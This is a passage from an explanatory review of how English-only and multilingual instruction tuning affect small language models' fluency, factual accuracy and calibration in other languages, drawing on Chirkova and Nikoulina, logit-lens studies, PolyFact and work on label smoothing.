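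The judges agreed almost perfectly on harmlessness because both gave the top mark to at least 96% of replies in every language. Average human scores ranged from 1.93 to 2.00. The prompts asked for things like recipes, trip recommendations and synonyms, and few of them gave a model any occasion to cause harm. The LIMA model scored a perfect 2.00 for harmlessness in Russian while scoring 0.84 for fluency. A model that would readily explain how to steal a car could also have scored 2.00, because no prompt asked for that.

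### Learning rate and overfitting to English

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters. In its simplest form, a step is

θ ← θ − η∇L

where θ stands for the parameters, ∇L is the gradient of the loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and η is the learning rate. Chirkova and Nikoulina used Adam, a method that rescales the gradient for each parameter, but η still controls the size of the step.

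The researchers trained each configuration at three learning rates and chose among them using automatic checks of language, spelling and relevance. With full fine-tuning, the lowest rate, 0.000001, left the models undertrained, and their replies were less relevant in some languages. The highest, 0.0001, made them overfit to the tuning language, and more replies were in the wrong language or switched language partway through. The middle rate, 0.00001, worked well in all four languages. LoRA needed a rate ten times higher.

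This kind of overfitting arises because every reply in Dolly is in English, so the model can lower its loss by making English words more probable regardless of the prompt. The training data contains no French prompts to penalise this tendency. Large training steps can strengthen it until the model answers French questions in English.

A developer who tests only in English could choose a learning rate that damages the model's other languages without noticing. In earlier experiments on summarisation and question answering, Chirkova and Nikoulina found in *Key ingredients for effective zero-shot cross-lingual knowledge transfer in generative tasks* (2024) that higher learning rates usually gave slightly better results in English. Lowering the rate almost eliminated wrong-language output, and it often helped more than techniques designed to prevent it, such as freezing part of the network. These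 experiments used older models of a different design, with roughly 0.6 to 1.2 billion parameters, but Llama 2 showed the same pattern.

The developer doesn't need test data in every language users might speak. For question answering, Chirkova and Nikoulina chose the learning rate using Thai, Romanian and Vietnamese, then tested the models in Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Spanish. Performance in the two groups of languages rose and fell together.

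The learning rate may also explain part of the disagreement over how often English-tuned models answer in English when prompted in another language. Chen and colleagues found this failure common, while Chirkova and Nikoulina found it rare after tuning the rate. Their LoRA model scored as well on answering in the correct language as their fully fine-tuned one, so LoRA does not necessarily cause the problem.

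The model tuned on LIMA overfitted to English at all three learning rates, often replied in the wrong language and produced incoherent text. Chirkova and Nikoulina report that in Russian it made up many words from existing roots. In English it seemed nearly normal, with a helpfulness score of 1.60 and, by a narrow margin, the highest factuality of the four 13B models. They got similar results after cutting Dolly down to the same size, so the cause was probably the small number of examples rather than anything peculiar to LIMA. The number of examples needed isn't the same for every model. Shaham and colleagues got broad transfer from 4,640 examples with PaLM 2, which had far more multilingual pretraining.

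### Adding French, Portuguese and Russian training data

Wrong-language replies and incoherent text can come from the way a developer tunes a model, and the gap in factuality might too. If a model gets facts wrong in Portuguese because its tuning data had no examples of questions answered in Portuguese, adding some should help.

Chirkova and Nikoulina tested this by translating Dolly into French, Portuguese and Russian with NLLB-3.3B, a machine translation model. About a quarter of the training examples were in each of these languages and a quarter in English. The content of the instructions and replies stayed the same, so this is a fairly clean test of the effect of the tuning language. Each cell below gives the average mark in English, then the mean of the other three languages.

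| Base model | Tuning data | Factuality, human raters | Factuality, GPT-3.5 | Correct language, human raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 13B | English | 1.80 / 1.46 | 1.82 / 1.61 | 2.00 / 1.87 |
| Llama 2 13B | English and translations | 1.79 / 1.24 | 1.80 / 1.49 | 1.93 / 1.96 |
| Tower-7B | English | 1.87 / 1.31 | 1.70 / 1.59 | 2.00 / 1.89 |
| Tower-7B | English and translations | 1.82 / 1.26 | 1.73 / 1.54 | 1.87 / 1.92 |

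Factuality outside English did not improve for either base model, according to either judge. Human ratings for Llama 2 13B fell in all three languages, from 1.33 to 1.07 in French, 1.43 to 1.17 in Portuguese and 1.63 to 1.47 in Russian.

Each average for the other languages covers at most 90 replies, which is too few to show that the translations made the models less truthful. Given how widely the marks vary, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.11, even if every reply is treated as independent. The 13B model's average fell by 0.22, only about twice the standard error, and Tower-7B's fell by 0.05, well within it. But the same calculation makes it unlikely that the test missed a large improvement from the translations, such as the 0.34 gain the 13B model would have needed to close its gap with English.

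The translations did help the models reply in the right language. Outside English, Llama 2 13B's score for correct language rose from 1.87 to 1.96, and Tower-7B's from 1.89 to 1.92. This fits Kew and colleagues' finding that a little multilingual data helps most on tasks that penalise replies in the wrong language. It also fits the CoCo-CoLa experiments, in which the tuning language affected the language of a 1B model's answers far more than their accuracy.

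In earlier experiments on summarisation and question answering, Chirkova and Nikoulina also found no clear advantage in translated training data. Models trained only on English did at least as well as models trained on translations, given a good learning rate and, where necessary, some extra preparatory training. The scores in those experiments measured overlap with reference answers, so they support the result here only indirectly.

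The extra factual errors in other languages more likely come from what the model learned in pretraining, and how well it can retrieve that knowledge in each language, than from English-only tuning. If the tuning were the cause, giving the control the same instructions in those languages should have removed at least some of the errors, but it did not. The sports prompts also support this explanation, because the main model could explain the rules in English.

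The tuning may still have affected factual accuracy. The LIMA model and the main model were both tuned only on English, and their factuality scores in English were close, at 1.83 and 1.80. Outside English, the LIMA model scored 1.16 and the main model 1.46. Using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning also coincided with a drop outside English, from 1.46 to 1.29, but no drop in English. The LoRA difference could be chance, although GPT-3.5's ratings showed one of similar size. The LIMA difference is less likely to be chance, and it probably reflects the general breakdown of the model's output in other languages. A bad English-only recipe can make a model less accurate in other languages, even if adding translations to a good recipe doesn't improve accuracy.

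The control is not proof, partly because translating Dolly adds no new facts. If the English version never explains the offside rule, the Portuguese version doesn't either. The experiment shows the effect of training on the same material in more languages, but it cannot show what a developer would gain from conversations written by Portuguese speakers about the things they ask. *The Art of Asking* (2025) cites earlier research in which natural data in the target language could outperform translated data, particularly on tests that require free-text answers and tests written in that language.

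Translation errors could also have hidden a real benefit. If NLLB garbled a name or reversed a claim, the model learned from a false reply. There are signs of damage in the scores. The 13B model's helpfulness outside English fell from 1.35 to 1.09 after training on translations, and Tower-7B's fluency fell from 1.94 to 1.78. Later papers treat such damage as a general problem. *Task-Preserving Multilingual Instruction Tuning for Open-Ended QA in WMT 2026 MIST* (2026) cites evidence that inconsistencies in translated instruction data can make models worse at following instructions. *MIDB* (2025) lists errors already present in the English source as another common fault, though it is describing datasets written by a model, and Dolly was written by people.

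The test prompts may have favoured English too. They were originally in English, and some concern American life, which English text covers far better than French or Russian text. A test built from questions about Brazilian football or Russian schools might have shown a smaller gap with English, or none. It might also have made Portuguese or Russian training data more likely to help.

Chirkova and Nikoulina acknowledge that all three languages have plenty of text online, and they expect transfer to be harder for languages with less. The result may not hold for Greek or Icelandic, in which Llama 2 produced mostly nonsense when Kew and colleagues tested it. In such languages the model may lack the vocabulary and grammar to state a fact it learned from English text. Training on replies in the language might then improve accuracy just by making the output intelligible, or it might equally make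 false answers more fluent.

The experiment also has no untuned baseline, since Chirkova and Nikoulina compared English-only tuning only with multilingual tuning. Both could have made Llama 2 less truthful by a similar amount, for instance by training it to give a full answer even when it lacked the facts. A researcher could test for this by giving the base model the same factual questions, with a few worked examples in the prompt to show the format, and comparing its answers in each language with those of the tuned models.

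## Why a fact given correctly in English comes out wrong in another language

Chirkova and Nikoulina's results suggest that Llama 2 makes more factual errors outside English for a reason that predates its dialogue tuning. Several research groups have since studied the internals of small models to find where facts given correctly in English are lost in other languages. They mostly used base models, which already make the same kind of error.

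### Measuring what carries over

Suppose a tester asks a model about 100 facts, first in English and then in Malay. The model gets 70 right in English, 40 right in Malay and 35 right in both. Its accuracy is therefore 70% in English and 40% in Malay. Of the 70 facts it gets right in English, it gets half right in Malay too.

Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, use a slightly different measure called cross-lingual consistency. It divides the number of facts that are right in both languages by the number that are right in at least one:

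consistency = 35 / (70 + 40 − 35) = 35 / 75 ≈ 47%

This figure is hard to interpret without the accuracies behind it. Here it could be at most 57% (40 out of 70), even if every fact the model got right in Malay was also right in English. If getting a fact right in one language were independent of getting it right in the other, about 28 facts would be right in both, and consistency would be 34%. Consistency can also drop when a model improves. If further training raised English accuracy to 80% and left Malay at 40%, with 36 facts now right in both, consistency would fall to 43%.

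*Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal et al., 2025) scores recall within a language and transfer between languages separately. In its tests of 10,000 facts about countries across 13 languages, even the leading models of early 2025 often failed to recall in one language a fact they gave correctly in another.

### From question to answer inside a small model

To answer a Chinese question about the capital of Canada, a model has to connect the country's Chinese name to what it learned about the country, retrieve the capital and express it in Chinese. It can make an error at any of these steps. Much of the evidence suggests that the model retrieves the fact in a representation that languages partly share.

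Most of this evidence comes from a technique known as the logit lens. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which updates a vector h for every token. At the end, the model multiplies the last vector by a matrix U and converts the result into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens does the same with a vector from an earlier layer ℓ:

p⁽ℓ⁾ = softmax(U h⁽ℓ⁾)

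Roughly, this gives the word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. The readings are less trustworthy in the early layers.

Wang and colleagues applied the technique to Llama 2 7B and to a BLOOM model with 560 million parameters. They built KLAR, a test set of 2,619 facts in 17 languages, and tested each model in the languages it covers. In Llama 2, the correct answer starts to rise in the ranking at about layer 12, both in English and in the language of the question. From about layer 28 of 32, the English word falls while the word in the question's language keeps rising.

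In Llama 2's middle and upper layers, most of the top-ranked words are English even when the question is Chinese. In BLOOM, whose pretraining was more balanced across languages, they are a mixture of English, French, Spanish and other languages in Latin script. The shared representation therefore leans towards English in some models but isn't simply English.

In one Chinese test, "Ottawa" appeared in English in Llama 2's middle layers, but the model then answered "Toronto" in Chinese. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in many errors. The correct answer became more likely through the middle layers, but a wrong one became likelier than it at the end. They conclude that the errors arise mainly when the answer is expressed in the target language.

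*Paths Not Taken*, by Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), attributes more of the errors to retrieval. They tested Llama 3.2 3B on 477 facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. Outside English, the model answered correctly only 21.3% of the time. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English word ranked first at layer 21, but the model failed to convert it into the target language. In the other 78.3%, the correct English word did not rank first at that layer.

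Some of this disagreement comes from which errors each study examined. Wang and colleagues focused on facts the model got right in English, which makes failures of expression more likely to stand out. Lu and colleagues counted every error, including those on facts the model also got wrong in English. English accuracy on their test set was 61%, so such facts could account for almost half of the errors in the other languages.

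The split also depends on the layer. At layer 26, close to the output, the correct English word ranked first in about 51% of the errors. Some of these may be correct answers in English rather than factual errors.

### What happens when researchers intervene

Reading the layers shows only what accompanies an error. Changing the activations and watching the answer gives better evidence of a cause.

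Lu and colleagues asked the model to translate the answer words directly, and it got 56.1% of them right, so it could produce many of the words it had failed to give as answers. They then averaged the model's activations over translation prompts, subtracted the average activations over factual questions, and added the difference at layer 21 while the model answered a question. When the correct English word was already present, this raised the rate of successful conversion from 39.6% to 67.7%.

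Switching off the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that matter most for recalling facts in English damaged correct answers in the other languages but had almost no effect on wrong ones. This suggests that the model uses its English recall mechanism when it answers correctly in Korean, for example, and fails to use it when it answers wrongly. Adding a second vector, averaged from prompts that contained five worked examples, made the model use this mechanism more often. Together, the two vectors raised accuracy outside English by 19 points on average.

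But putting five worked examples in the prompt worked better than the vectors. Without examples, the model got 2.4% of the Chinese test questions right. Part of the apparent retrieval failure was probably the base model failing to treat the prompt as a request for a short factual answer. Dialogue tuning teaches a model to respond to such requests, so English tuning might help with this part of the problem in other languages.

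Wang and colleagues tried to repair expression by skipping the last layers, using a linear function from a late layer to the final one. They fitted the function separately for each language, on facts the model had already answered correctly. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% for Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% for BLOOM. Fine-tuning on a similar number of facts gave 72.3% and 31.7%. The shortcut removed only about a sixth of Llama 2's errors, so either failures of expression cause only a minority of them or a linear function is too crude a repair.

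### Names are a weak point

A model cannot properly begin to retrieve a fact if it fails to recognise the subject of the question. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, tested 12 base models with roughly 1 to 13 billion parameters. They asked each model to translate the subject of every fact, such as the name of a country, between all pairs of the 17 KLAR languages. Models tended to answer more consistently across the language pairs in which they translated subjects better, with a correlation above 0.7 in every model.

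That correlation alone is weak evidence, because a model would do badly on both tasks in any language with little pretraining data. Liu and colleagues provide stronger evidence: when they put the English name of the subject into the prompt, accuracy and consistency rose substantially. Models trained mainly on English improved most. Developers can do this without retraining the model if they have an outside source for the English name, such as a list of place names.

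Writing systems seem to matter a great deal. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) found that a shared script predicted successful transfer better than a shared language or language family did. Supplying the key names in their original language helped most when the question was in a different script. Training two models to reason about possible transliterations of a name also narrowed the gap. The study tested large reasoning models, so the size of the effect may differ in small ones, but the problem evidently does not disappear with scale.

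### Scattered answers or a wrong favourite

In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) study a model's answers rather than its layers. A chat model usually picks its words at random according to their probabilities, so its answer to the same question can vary. In a second language, its most likely answer may be different, which they call biased error. Or the most likely answer may stay the same but become less probable, so wrong answers come up more often, which they call unbiased error.

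In their model, the probabilities of the possible answers are softmax(αz), where z ranks the answers and α sets how concentrated the probability is on the top one. An error is unbiased if z stays the same in the second language and α shrinks. Suppose there are ten possible answers, and the language model gives the right one 90% of the time and each of the others equally often. If α halves, the right answer drops to 50% and each wrong one rises to about 5.6%. The right answer is still nine times as likely as any other answer, but someone who asks once gets a wrong answer half the time. A tester who asks ten times and takes the most common answer will almost always get the right one.

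Piratla and colleagues tested five large models this way, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. One of their datasets contains questions based on Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language. The difference between languages shrank steadily as they combined more answers per question, up to ten. They estimate that the error was unbiased for about 90% of these questions, and for about 95% in a multiple-choice dataset. When a model answered very consistently in the original language, the difference nearly vanished.

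One example from Piratla and colleagues fits their explanation less well. The Indian organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded in 1992, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers in other languages scatter around that year, though 1992 was not necessarily the most common answer. With the randomness turned off, the model gave 1986 every time. Piratla and colleagues suspect that turning it off introduces another error by changing the text the model writes before its answer.

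The two accounts partly overlap, since a weak link between the shared representation and Hebrew could itself make the answers vary between attempts. Repeated sampling would still show whether a majority vote can fix the error. A vote works if "Ottawa" is the most common answer over many attempts. If "Toronto" is more common, voting will keep returning the wrong answer, and the agreement between attempts may look like certainty.

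The results for small models suggest that they often rank a wrong answer first. Wang and colleagues, and Lu and colleagues, looked at the words the model ranked highest, not at random draws. If random variation between draws were the only problem, the right answer would still have ranked first, but often it did not, at least for the first token of the answer. Large models, with much more multilingual training, may more often rank the right answer first but give it too little probability. Piratla and colleagues say their analysis may not apply to languages with little training data.

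A useful next experiment would sample dozens of answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter model before and after English dialogue tuning. It would show whether the tuning changes the model's most likely answer or only how likely that answer is.

When Piratla and colleagues translated questions but left the names in their original language, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60–70% of the accuracy they had lost when the names were translated too.

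### Facts about Singapore, taught in English

The base models above learned their facts in pretraining. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own English documents also wants to know whether the model can answer customers' questions about them in other languages.

Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CCL-XCoT*, tested this with questions about Singaporean culture. They tuned Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on 10,000 English examples on the subject and on Alpaca's general English instructions. They then translated 500 test questions into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Language experts judged an answer hallucination-free only if it was complete and contained no factual error. So an answer failed if it correctly explained "kampong spirit", the neighbourliness of traditional village life, but left out its origins.

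The table gives the percentage of hallucination-free answers in Chinese, Malay and Tamil, in that order.

| Training | Gemma 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English only | 9 / 16 / 1 | 4 / 18 / 2 |
| English only, with retrieved passages in the prompt | 53 / 50 / 30 | 58 / 52 / 31 |
| CrossIn, an earlier method based on translated data | 50 / 51 / 28 | 49 / 53 / 26 |
| Reasoning in English (XCoT) | 48 / 55 / 38 | 50 / 41 / 43 |
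| Full method (CCL-XCoT) | 71 / 66 / 60 | 74 / 63 / 55 |

The English-only models did very poorly. More than 90% of the Tamil hallucinations were unrelated to the question, so the models had apparently failed to understand it. In Chinese and Malay, they more often added unnecessary detail or misread local terms such as *cendol*, a dessert.

Zheng and colleagues also report that 85% of answers from a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, were hallucination-free in English, compared with 50% in Malay, 42% in Chinese and 24% in Tamil, a low-resource language. They give no English scores for the two small models after English-only tuning, and no scores for either model before tuning. The low figures in the table therefore cannot show whether tuning made the models worse in these languages, or by how much.

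Their remedy has two stages. The first continues pretraining on 100,000 sentence pairs and then 10,000 paragraph pairs for each combination of English and another language. Alongside the usual prediction task, the model learns to give translations similar internal vectors. For an English sentence sᵢ and its translation tᵢ, the added loss in one direction is

−log [ exp(sim(sᵢ, tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(sᵢ, tⱼ)/τ) ]

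where sim measures the similarity of two vectors and τ is a fixed constant. The loss is small when a sentence is much closer to its own translation than to the other sentences in the batch. This is called contrastive learning.

The second stage teaches the model to reason and answer in English, then give the answer in the user's language. For this, Zheng and colleagues used 3,000 question–answer pairs per language, also about Singapore, with reasoning written by ChatGPT-4o. None of the pairs tested the same knowledge as the 500 test questions.

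The English-only models had no such examples in Chinese, Malay or Tamil, so their low scores are a poor baseline for judging the value of English reasoning. CrossIn is a fairer comparison because it also uses data in other languages. XCoT alone scored about the same as CrossIn in Chinese. In Malay, it scored slightly higher with Gemma and clearly lower with Llama. Tamil was the only language where it scored higher with both models, by 10 and 17 points. Adding contrastive training raised scores further in every language.

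The success of CrossIn may not contradict Chirkova and Nikoulina's finding that translated data did not improve factual accuracy, because the English-only models behaved differently. Chirkova and Nikoulina's mostly gave sensible replies in the right language, while those in the CrossIn experiment gave irrelevant ones. When a model cannot follow a question in Tamil, examples in Tamil can improve its answers a great deal before factual knowledge becomes the limit. The models also learned the facts at different stages. Zheng and colleagues added local knowledge in English during tuning, and facts learned that late may carry over to other languages less well than those from pretraining.

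They also tuned different parts of Gemma separately. Tuning only layers 9 to 19 produced the most answers without hallucinations, more than tuning the whole model, while tuning only the earliest layers made the results worse. This fits the idea of a shared representation in the middle layers. Rahmati and colleagues had found that the choice of output language depends more on the final layers, so a developer may need to address hallucination and output language in different layers.

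### Training twelve languages to agree

*PolyFact* (Von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared several remedies on the same dataset of 58,807 facts from Wikidata, a public database, written as multiple-choice questions in 12 languages. It started from two base models, OLMo-2-7B, which was pretrained mainly on English, and Qwen-2.5-7B, which is more multilingual. All the training covered all 12 languages, so the study did not test English-only tuning.

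Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to give the correct answer in each language separately. DCO makes the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers more alike across languages. CM-Align uses the model's behaviour in English as the standard for the other languages.

GRPO has the model produce several answers, scores them, and makes the better ones more likely. Von Rad and colleagues had the model answer each question in all 12 languages, in eight rounds. An answer got 1 point if correct, 0 for a wrong option and −0.5 if it matched none of the options. The score for a round was the sum of these points, plus one if all 12 answers were correct. If every answer to a question gets the same reward, there is no better answer to reinforce, so training concentrates on facts with mixed results.

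The table gives percentages for the base models and changes in percentage points after each kind of training. In the PolyFact column, the first number is for nine high-resource languages and the second for Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili. For KLAR, where the model writes the answer itself, the first number is for languages used in training and the second for ten others.

| Model and training | PolyFact accuracy | Facts right in all 12 languages | KLAR accuracy |
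| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2-7B, base | 46.7 / 37.5 | 1.7 | 24.6 / 13.3 |
| SFT | +4.1 / +3.7 | +0.1 | +1.3 / −0.3 |
| DCO | +0.9 / +2.0 | +4.7 | +6.3 / +4.0 |
| CM-Align | +3.1 / +1.1 | +2.6 | +11.8 / +8.9 |
| GRPO | +2.7 / +1.4 | +0.2 | +8.4 / +5.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, base | 54.2 / 42.3 | 5.3 | 47.7 / 35.8 |
| SFT | +6.9 / +5.8 | +3.4 | +2.8 / +4.1 |
| DCO | +5.2 / +5.8 | +6.5 | −0.6 / +0.1 |
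| CM-Align | +2.9 / +1.8 | +1.6 | +5.6 / +3.2 |
| GRPO | +5.2 / +3.4 | +2.4 | +9.4 / +8.2 |

SFT was best or joint best on the multiple-choice format used in its training, but it did little to improve written answers, especially in OLMo. DCO gave the largest gains in consistency but did not improve Qwen's written answers. Even with DCO, Qwen got only about 12% of the facts right in all 12 languages.

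The KLAR column matters most for a chat assistant, since users don't supply a list of options. CM-Align worked best for OLMo and GRPO for Qwen. Von Rad and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, because English is a particularly strong guide for a model that learned mostly from English. That is plausible, but two models are little evidence for a general rule. CM-Align also lowered Qwen's accuracy on Global MMLU, the general knowledge test, by 2.0 points in high-resource languages and 3.2 in low-resource ones, compared with 0.6 and 2.1 points for GRPO.

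GRPO improved OLMo's accuracy on KLAR mostly by reducing incoherent answers, such as a random number, the word "what" or a mixture of languages, which had been the model's most common failure. In Arabic, for example, accuracy rose from 7.9% to 20.7%. The gains are therefore less about facts than they first appear. Von Rad and colleagues also found cases where GRPO helped the model express a fact it had already retrieved. In one Spanish example, the base model had retrieved "London" but failed to produce "Londres", and GRPO corrected it.

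In French, Spanish and Russian, however, GRPO created nearly as many English answers as it removed. Names of people, companies and places made up 61–76% of the answers that got worse in these languages. Wikidata often lists such names in their English form even in its entries for other languages, so training rewarded the model for answering in English.

Parallel text helped Zheng and colleagues but not von Rad and colleagues, who continued pretraining on 235.5 million tokens of text, mostly translated TED talks, without a contrastive loss. KLAR accuracy fell by 7.5 points for OLMo and 8.8 for Qwen in the trained languages, and by 5.0 and 12.0 points in the others. Multiple-choice accuracy barely changed for OLMo, which suggests that the model still had the facts but the extra training had made it worse at writing them out.

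## Confidence that rises without accuracy

A model that lacks a fact can avoid hallucinating by hedging or declining to answer. This works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong. Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022), in *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*, found that models with no training examples in a language were poorly calibrated in it if the language was low-resource or unlike English. *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (2023) reports similarly poor calibration outside English in models with 110 million to 7 billion parameters.

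*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the problem comes from dialogue tuning. It compares the confidence and accuracy of three base models, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, before and after tuning. In many cases, confidence rose much more than accuracy, including in a language absent from the tuning data.

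### Expected calibration error

The main measure is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts a model's N answers into bins by confidence, for example one bin for answers with 80% to 90% confidence. For each bin Bₘ, the evaluator compares the average confidence with the share of answers that are right, then averages the differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

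Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right, which is 75%. It gives the other 40 with 50% confidence and gets 18 right, which is 45%. Then

ECE = 0.6 × |0.75 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.45 − 0.50| = 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11

so confidence is off by 11 percentage points on average. Because the formula uses absolute differences, a model that is too hesitant by the same amount gets the same score.

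A model can also have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right 30% of the time and always reports 30% confidence, its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to trust. One baseline in *Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) guessed at random which answers were right, using only an overall accuracy figure, and had an ECE of just 0.04 on one test.

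### Before and after tuning

Huang and colleagues used three tuning datasets: Alpaca, OpenHermes (synthetic data for general-purpose assistants) and a mixture they call Tulu3Mixture. Alpaca is the English set that Chen and colleagues used. Huang and colleagues don't list the languages in the other two, and they describe their tuning data as "high-resource" rather than English-only, so the Alpaca results are the safest evidence about tuning in English alone.

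For each multiple-choice question, the probabilities the model gave the options were rescaled to add up to 1. The most probable option was the model's answer, and its rescaled probability was the model's confidence. The table gives average accuracy (%) and expected calibration error (ECE) on Global MMLU across all 42 languages.

| Model | Before tuning | After Alpaca | After OpenHermes | After Tulu3Mixture |
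| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32.6 / 0.051 | 37.0 / 0.242 | 37.2 / 0.317 | 35.9 / 0.185 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.4 / 0.041 | 34.8 / 0.192 | 37.2 / 0.053 | 39.1 / 0.066 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.1 / 0.023 | 44.0 / 0.162 | 43.9 / 0.071 | 44.0 / 0.073 |

Fine-tuning on OpenHermes raised Gemma's accuracy by 4.6 points but multiplied its expected calibration error (ECE) by six. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence after tuning was about 69%, although it answered only 37% of the questions correctly. The entropy of its answer probabilities fell from 1.79 to 0.95 bits, where 2 bits would mean that all four options were equally likely.

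After tuning on OpenHermes, Gemma became far more overconfident than the larger models. It is the only model below 7 billion parameters, but it also comes from a different family, so size may not explain the gap. Mistral and Llama also became badly overconfident after tuning on Alpaca. The tuning data seems to matter at least as much as size. The learning rate could matter too, since Huang and colleagues tried four rates between 0.000005 and 0.0001.

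They also used MMLU-ProX, a harder test with up to ten options per question in 29 languages. Gemma's average ECE also rose on this test, from 0.040 to 0.171 after OpenHermes. But the test's averages are hard to reconcile with its results for individual languages, so the Global MMLU figures are more dependable. For example, Gemma's average accuracy after OpenHermes is 25.3%, but it scored only 21.4% in English and less in French, Hindi and Arabic.

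### Yoruba and English

The averages include languages both in and outside the tuning data, so they don't isolate what happens in an untuned language. Huang and colleagues single out Yoruba, a West African language that they say is absent from the tuning data. Each cell gives accuracy (%) and ECE in Yoruba.

| Model | Before tuning | After Alpaca | After OpenHermes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 27.6 / 0.068 | 28.9 / 0.141 | 29.6 / 0.240 |
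| Mistral 7B | 26.5 / 0.069 | 26.6 / 0.176 | 28.9 / 0.064 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8 / 0.052 | 32.0 / 0.113 | 31.0 / 0.054 |

None of the models did much better on the Yoruba questions than the 25% expected from guessing, before or after tuning. Gemma's average confidence was at most 34% before tuning. After tuning on OpenHermes, it was about 54%, assuming the model was overconfident in every bin. Tuning on Alpaca more than doubled each of the three models' expected calibration error (ECE) in Yoruba but raised their accuracy by at most 1.3 points.

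This corresponds to a larger α in Piratla and colleagues' formula, softmax(αz). Suppose the four options start at 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%. If tuning multiplies α by five and leaves the ranking z unchanged, the first option rises to about 52%. The model still chooses the same answer, so its accuracy doesn't change, but it is much more confident. The small gains in accuracy show that tuning also changed some rankings.

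Alpaca also raised ECE in English, from 0.032 to 0.249 for Gemma and from 0.022 to 0.234 for Mistral. These increases are larger than in Yoruba. Overconfidence is therefore a general effect of this kind of tuning and doesn't seem to be caused by leaving a language out of the data. But Yoruba speakers miss out on most of the benefit. OpenHermes raised Gemma's accuracy by 6.8 points in English but only 2.0 in Yoruba.

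After tuning on OpenHermes, Gemma's ECE was 0.395 in Ukrainian, 0.240 in Yoruba and 0.187 in Amharic, so the damage was not always greatest in the languages with the least text. Perhaps a model needs some ability in a language before tuning can make it strongly favor one option. Languages in which the model has middling ability would then be the riskiest, because it would be confident but still often wrong.

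Huang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes the model's internal representations of different prompts less varied, which earlier theoretical work links to worse calibration on unfamiliar data. They do not test this explanation directly.

### Label smoothing

Their remedy is label smoothing, an older technique that changes the target during training. Normally, the target is a probability of 1 for the next token of the reply and 0 for every other token. Label smoothing takes a small share β away from the right token and spreads it over all K tokens in the vocabulary. The loss for one token becomes

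L = − Σₖ [(1 − β)δₖ + β/K] log pₖ

where pₖ is the model's probability for token k, and δₖ is 1 for the right token and 0 for the rest. With β = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the target is just over 0.9 for the right token and one in a million for each of the others. The ordinary loss keeps falling as the probability of the right token approaches 1. The smoothed loss starts to rise again once that probability passes its target, so training stops pushing the model towards certainty.

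The table shows average ECE on Global MMLU without smoothing and then with β = 0.1.

| Model | Alpaca | OpenHermes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.242 / 0.170 | 0.317 / 0.044 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.192 / 0.159 | 0.053 / 0.043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.162 / 0.131 | 0.071 / 0.032 |

With OpenHermes, smoothing returned Gemma to roughly its original calibration, while accuracy slipped only from 37.2% to 37.0%. It also reduced ECE in Yoruba from 0.240 to 0.065 without any Yoruba training data. Smoothing is attractive to a small team because it only requires a change to the loss.

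The results with Alpaca are weaker. Smoothing removed less than a third of Gemma's average error, and in some languages it made calibration worse. Mistral's ECE in Amharic rose from 0.144 without smoothing to 0.204 with β = 0.1 and 0.321 with β = 0.2. The higher setting also reduced Mistral's accuracy in English from 54.4% to 46.9%. A developer would need to check calibration in several languages before relying on this method.

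In Yoruba, smoothing removed the model's false confidence, but ECE can't show whether the model became any better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. With smoothing, the entropy of Gemma's probabilities was 1.84 bits, slightly higher than before tuning. The model was close to treating all four options as equally likely, which is reasonable when it answers 29% of questions correctly.

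Ahuja and colleagues had also found that label smoothing and temperature scaling helped in untuned languages. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by a constant T after training. In the formula above, this means dividing α by T, which lowers confidence without changing the chosen answer. A few examples in the target language often reduced the error much further.

### From probabilities to assertions

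A multiple-choice test gives the model a fixed set of answers, so the model doesn't have to write its own. In conversation, a low probability for the next word may reflect only a choice of phrasing, since "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" are equally good answers. Users also see words like "probably" rather than a percentage. These experiments therefore don't show that English-tuned models hedge less in Yoruba conversations or hallucinate more often.

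These results show a risk for any system that uses a model's probabilities to decide when to hold back. Suppose a chat application displays a message that it is unsure whenever confidence is below 50%. Before tuning, most of Gemma's Yoruba answers would have triggered this message. After tuning on OpenHermes, many more would pass the threshold and appear without the message, though most would still be wrong.

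Some systems use the same kind of threshold to pass difficult questions from a small model to a larger one. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) reviews the evidence on calibration outside English and questions whether confidence is a reliable signal for this purpose in every language.

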